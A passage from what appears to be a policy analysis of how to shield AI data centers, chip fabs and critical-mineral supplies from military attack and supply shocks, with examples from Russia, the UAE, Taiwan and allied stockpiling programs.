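| Several smaller sites | One strike, fire or power cut | Slower training; more sites to guard | Mixed; Ukraine hit three distant Yandex sites in four days |
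| Hardening or burying | Drones, debris and arson | Money, construction time and harder cooling | Little for large AI sites |
| Air and drone defense | Drones and missiles | Scarce interceptors | Poor at single sites |
| Copies in another country | Any attack on one country | Low for data, high for spare chips | Good for data |

AI computing can be done far from its users more easily than most computing can. No users are waiting for answers while a model trains, and users of a finished model would hardly notice the delay. Light crosses 5,000 kilometers of fiber in about 25 milliseconds, so a round trip would take about a twentieth of a second. Finding enough electricity in a remote place is a harder problem than the delay.

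Some Russian companies were considering a move east of the Ural Mountains as early as 2023, according to *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026). Three years later, 80% to 90% of Russia's commercial data centers were still in the European part of the country, according to a market source cited in *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (Feoktistov, 2026). Ukraine greatly expanded its long-range drone attacks over that period, so an owner who moves now has to guess how far drones will be able to fly when the new site opens.

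Hardening can be worthwhile even if it doesn't protect the whole building. Generators and cooling units often stand outside, and a new generator takes about two years to arrive, so a net or wall around them could prevent a long closure. Some Russian operators have started by protecting this equipment. But in a leaked document, the oil company Rosneft admitted that defenses such as nets and smoke screens couldn't guarantee safety from explosions or debris.

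A bunker protects the chips much better, but they still need power from outside and a way to release their heat. The Lefdal Mine data center in Norway cools its servers with water from a fjord, which few other places could do. If the equipment outside a bunker is unprotected, the chips might survive an attack but sit idle for months.

Air defense around a single site has a poor record. Videos of the Yandex strikes show defenders firing small arms at the drones, and Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia’s biggest data centers* (2026) argues that site-level defenses can't stop a massed attack. None of the three Yandex sites was in the Moscow region, where Russia's air defenses are strongest. Those defenses may have deterred Ukraine, or it may have chosen easier targets first.

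The shortage of interceptors is a bigger obstacle to better air defense than cost. CSIS has put the price of a new Patriot battery with its missiles at about $1.1 billion, or 3% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI site. But Lockheed Martin delivered only about 620 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025, so a government that gave some to a data center would probably have to take them from a city or a military base.

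Storing copies of data abroad costs much less than keeping spare chips. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical list price for cloud storage, the 100,000 terabytes that Yandex may have lost would cost $2 million a month to keep elsewhere. A full duplicate of a one-gigawatt site would cost another $38 billion, so most companies can afford to keep only their essential services running after a large attack.

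### The UAE redraws its campus

The United Arab Emirates designed its 5-gigawatt AI complex as a single 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi, but officials began to rethink the plan soon after Iran's first attacks. Four people told Reuters that the project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

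The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. For the later phases, officials are considering building halls underground and keeping the most sensitive data, such as the military's, at sites inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

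G42, the Emirati company leading the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. These statements can both be true because the doubts mostly concern the later phases. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings, with 200 MW of capacity, were complete by December 8.

OpenAI, the intended first tenant, also told Reuters that it was making good progress. But it had not signed a lease, so it could wait to see the new design before committing.

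Dispersal should make a catastrophic loss less likely. If the 5 gigawatts were split equally among ten sites, a strike that closed one would remove a tenth of the capacity. But every site would still be within Iran's range, and the UAE's mountains, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, are closer to the Iranian coast than Abu Dhabi is. Ten sites would also need ten sets of guards and power connections. A Patriot battery for each would cost about $11 billion in all, or 7% of the price of the whole project if every gigawatt costs $30 billion like the first.

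Moving military data into a mountain would also weaken an enemy's legal case for attacking the commercial buildings.

Reuters couldn't determine how the changes would affect the project's cost or schedule.

### Bunkers and nets in Russia

After the October strikes, Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations that sort critical data centers into three categories. The top category covers strategic sites, whose loss would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. The other two cover sites that serve a region or industry and sites that mainly serve one company. The ministry recommends building new strategic sites underground or in bunkers, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026).

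Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) reports that the ministry wants owners of existing sites to make them harder to see from the air and build layered defenses around them, including electronic warfare equipment. The ministry also wants a coordination center through which operators can reach the military and the emergency services.

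The measures could raise providers' prices by as much as 10%. That seems too little to pay for bunkers, so the estimate probably covers nets and other additions to existing buildings. Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, is planning underground data centers and discussing one with the mining company Nornickel, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). Kommersant reported that a Rostelecom manager described three levels of protection: a backup site with copies of the data, several distant sites that share the work, and a buried data center for the most serious threats. The choice depends partly on the client's budget.

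### Can one training run use many sites?

Dispersal is easy for serving finished models but harder for training, because the chips have to keep exchanging results.

For a trillion-parameter model, one full exchange between two sites is about two terabytes, which takes 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. If the chips calculate for ten seconds and then wait for the exchange to finish, they are idle 80% of the time. With 100 such links, the wait falls to 0.4 seconds and the idle time to about 4%. A company can therefore recover most of the lost speed by adding fiber, if it can get enough.

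A company that trains a model across several sites can also have them exchange results less often. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested a method called DiLoCo, in which eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual and trained models just as well. Those models had at most 400 million parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. Microsoft said in 2025 that it was linking its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work on the same jobs.

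Splitting a job this way protects it only if the software can carry on after losing a site. Otherwise an attack on either site stops the whole run, and the company has doubled the number of places where that can happen.

### Data at home or abroad

Russia has begun to relax its ban on keeping citizens' data abroad. *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (Meduza, 2026) reports that a decree of November 2 lets a government commission authorize the use of foreign data centers if the Federal Security Service consents. Russian cloud servers are about 90% full, and some firms are looking for data centers in Kazakhstan, according to *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026).

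Governments have good reason to insist on local storage. A host country can seize or search servers, and a foreign provider can cut off access, as Microsoft did to Israel's Unit 8200. Encryption keeps the data secret but doesn't guarantee that its owner can reach it.

Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a data center in Luxembourg, which agreed to give them protections like those of an embassy. Ukraine did not change its law to let state data leave the country until days before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. It still moved a great deal of data, but a country with more warning could do so more calmly.

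### New fabs in other countries

No government can do much to shield Taiwan's fabs from a war, so several are paying companies to build elsewhere. The table lists the public support these governments announced between 2022 and 2025, and the companies' own target dates.

| Place | Support | Plants that matter most here | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion in grants, plus a 35% tax credit | Micron memory in Idaho; TSMC packaging in Arizona | 2027; 2029 |
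| European Union | €43 billion by 2030, including private money | TSMC venture in Dresden, for car and industrial chips | 2027 |
| Japan | Over ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) by 2030, for AI and chips | Rapidus, a new maker of leading-edge processors | 2027 |
| South Korea | 33 trillion won ($23 billion) | SK Hynix memory in Yongin | 2027 |

Subsidies don't always produce a fab. Germany promised Intel about €10 billion for a site in Magdeburg, but Intel canceled the project in 2025. That year, the European Court of Auditors forecast that the EU would have 11.7% of the world chip market in 2030, against a target of 20%. Very little of that share would be AI processors. The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus could matter more for AI, but it has not yet made chips in volume.

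Some of the new plants also leave existing dependencies in place. Yongin, in South Korea, is within range of North Korean missiles. SK Hynix is building a $3.9 billion plant in Indiana, due in 2028, that will stack and package high-bandwidth memory using silicon made in South Korea. Plants in Arizona can make processors but can't yet package them.

The higher price of American chips is bearable. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost 5% to 20% more than those from Taiwan. The time it takes to build plants is a bigger problem. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will be about 16 times as large in three years, so a packaging plant that seems large when it is designed may handle only a small share of chip packaging when it opens.

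Even so, being able to finish a moderate share of AI chips outside Taiwan would help a lot. In the worked example of a year-long interruption, the delay would fall from about ten months to about six if plants outside Taiwan could finish 40% of the chips instead of 10%.

### Does moving fabs endanger Taiwan?

Many Taiwanese fear that building fabs in Arizona gives the United States less reason to defend the island. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that the two countries each make half of the chips America needs, but Taiwan's government refused.

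Supporters of relocation reply that American interest in Taiwan is older than the island's chip industry. In 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, under which the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons. The United States might also find it easier to oppose a blockade of Taiwan if it made its own chips, because China could do less harm to its economy.

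Both effects are probably real, though nobody can measure them. But Taiwan isn't about to lose its importance, because no current program would bring the United States close to self-sufficiency in chips.

### Stockpiles, refineries and price guarantees

A stockpile bought in advance can help from the first day of a shortage. Japan bought 887 tons of yttrium oxide from China in the first nine months of 2025. At November 2026 prices, that amount would cost $8 million at the Chinese price and $1 billion at the European price.

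Governments do better, however, to stockpile metals than liquid helium or AI chips. Liquid helium boils away within weeks, and an AI chip loses much of its value while it sits unused in a warehouse.

| Place | Stockpile | New supply | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $12 billion reserve, announced in February 2026 | Tennessee smelter that will recover gallium and germanium | 2029 |
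| European Union | First joint stockpile in preparation | Gallium plant in Greece, 50 tons a year | 2028 |
| Japan | Usually 60 days, up to 180 for some metals | Share in an Australian gallium plant, 100 tons a year | 2026 at the earliest |
| South Korea | Goal of 100 days, up from 54 | Gallium line at Onsan, about 15 tons a year | 2028 |

The three gallium plants with a stated output would together make about 165 tons a year, slightly more than China's net exports in 2022. If they all opened and stayed in business, they would largely end China's hold over gallium. Staying in business is harder than opening, because China could bankrupt them by lifting its restrictions and letting the price collapse.

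A price guarantee removes that risk. In July 2025 the US Defense Department promised the rare-earth company MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium and praseodymium, which go into magnets. If the market price were $60 and the company sold 6,000 tons in a year, taxpayers would owe:

($110 − $60) × 6,000,000 = $300 million

They would owe nothing if the price stayed above $110. Chipmakers need much smaller amounts of gallium and yttrium, so similar guarantees for those materials should cost less.

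Japan's experience shows that this kind of support works slowly. After China held back rare earths in 2010, a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, the Australian producer. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. But Lynas supplied mostly the lighter rare earths, and Japan still ran short of yttrium in 2026.

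Recycling requires scrap but no new mines. The EU wants recycling to cover 25% of its yearly use of strategic materials by 2030, and wants no more than 65% of any of them to come from one outside country. Companies are not required to meet these goals. TSMC's recovery of helium is more impressive because the gas never leaves the fab, so TSMC doesn't have to collect it from elsewhere.

Agreements among allies cost little but require trust. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports and act together in an emergency. The United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains, with Japan, South Korea and others in December 2025, but it does not require signatories to hold stocks or act together. Until allies promise to share their metals in a shortage, each has to plan without counting on the others.

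### Who should pay?

A company can work out whether a defense is worth its price. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion. Suppose burying it adds $3 billion and cuts the chance of total loss by four-fifths (both figures are invented). If that chance was 5% a year, burying the site would save an average of $1.5 billion a year and pay for itself in about two years. If it was 0.1%, that would take about a century. Owners in the Gulf, where the risk is higher, might therefore bury their sites, but owners in Tennessee have no reason to.

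That calculation leaves out the losses an outage causes for everyone else. The Yandex strikes stopped payments and court sessions, and Yandex bears only part of that loss, so it will tend to spend less on protection than the country would want.

Russia makes companies bear the cost of keeping its digital services running. A November decree requires private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity for this purpose, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Private Data Centers to Set Aside 10% of Capacity* (2026). If a data center lacks spare capacity, the digital ministry wants its operator to disconnect "non-priority clients," according to Meduza's *Russian data center operators to be required to disconnect ‘non-priority clients’* (2026). A further decree on December 7 lets the state take indefinite control of companies that don't comply.

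The government doesn't plan to pay for the reserve, which is worth up to 20 billion rubles (about $240 million) a year, according to *Putin issues data center order after Ukrainian drone attacks* (Cole, 2026). Vedomosti's *Владельцев ЦОДов обязали за 10 дней зарезервировать 10% мощностей* (2026) reports that operators accept that the measure is justified but fear it will worsen the shortage for businesses. Their fear is reasonable, because the reserve adds no servers and so keeps a government service online by pushing another customer off. It also makes new data centers less profitable when Russia needs more of them. Operators can reduce the loss by renting out the reserved space at a discount to customers who agree to leave within 24 hours.

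The United States has spent more public money on chips and has recently asked for equity in return. In August 2025, it took a stake of about 10% in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in government funding.

The case for public money is strong when the benefits spread widely. A war over Taiwan would cost an estimated $10.6 trillion. If new fabs reduced that by a tenth, which is only a guess, and the chance of war were 1% a year, they would save the world an average of $10.6 billion a year. Those savings would exceed the $39 billion in American grants in under four years, and nearly all of them would go to people who own no part of a fab.

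The case for taxpayers buying a company's air defenses is weaker if the company chooses to build within range of Iran, because the subsidy gives it less reason to build somewhere safer.
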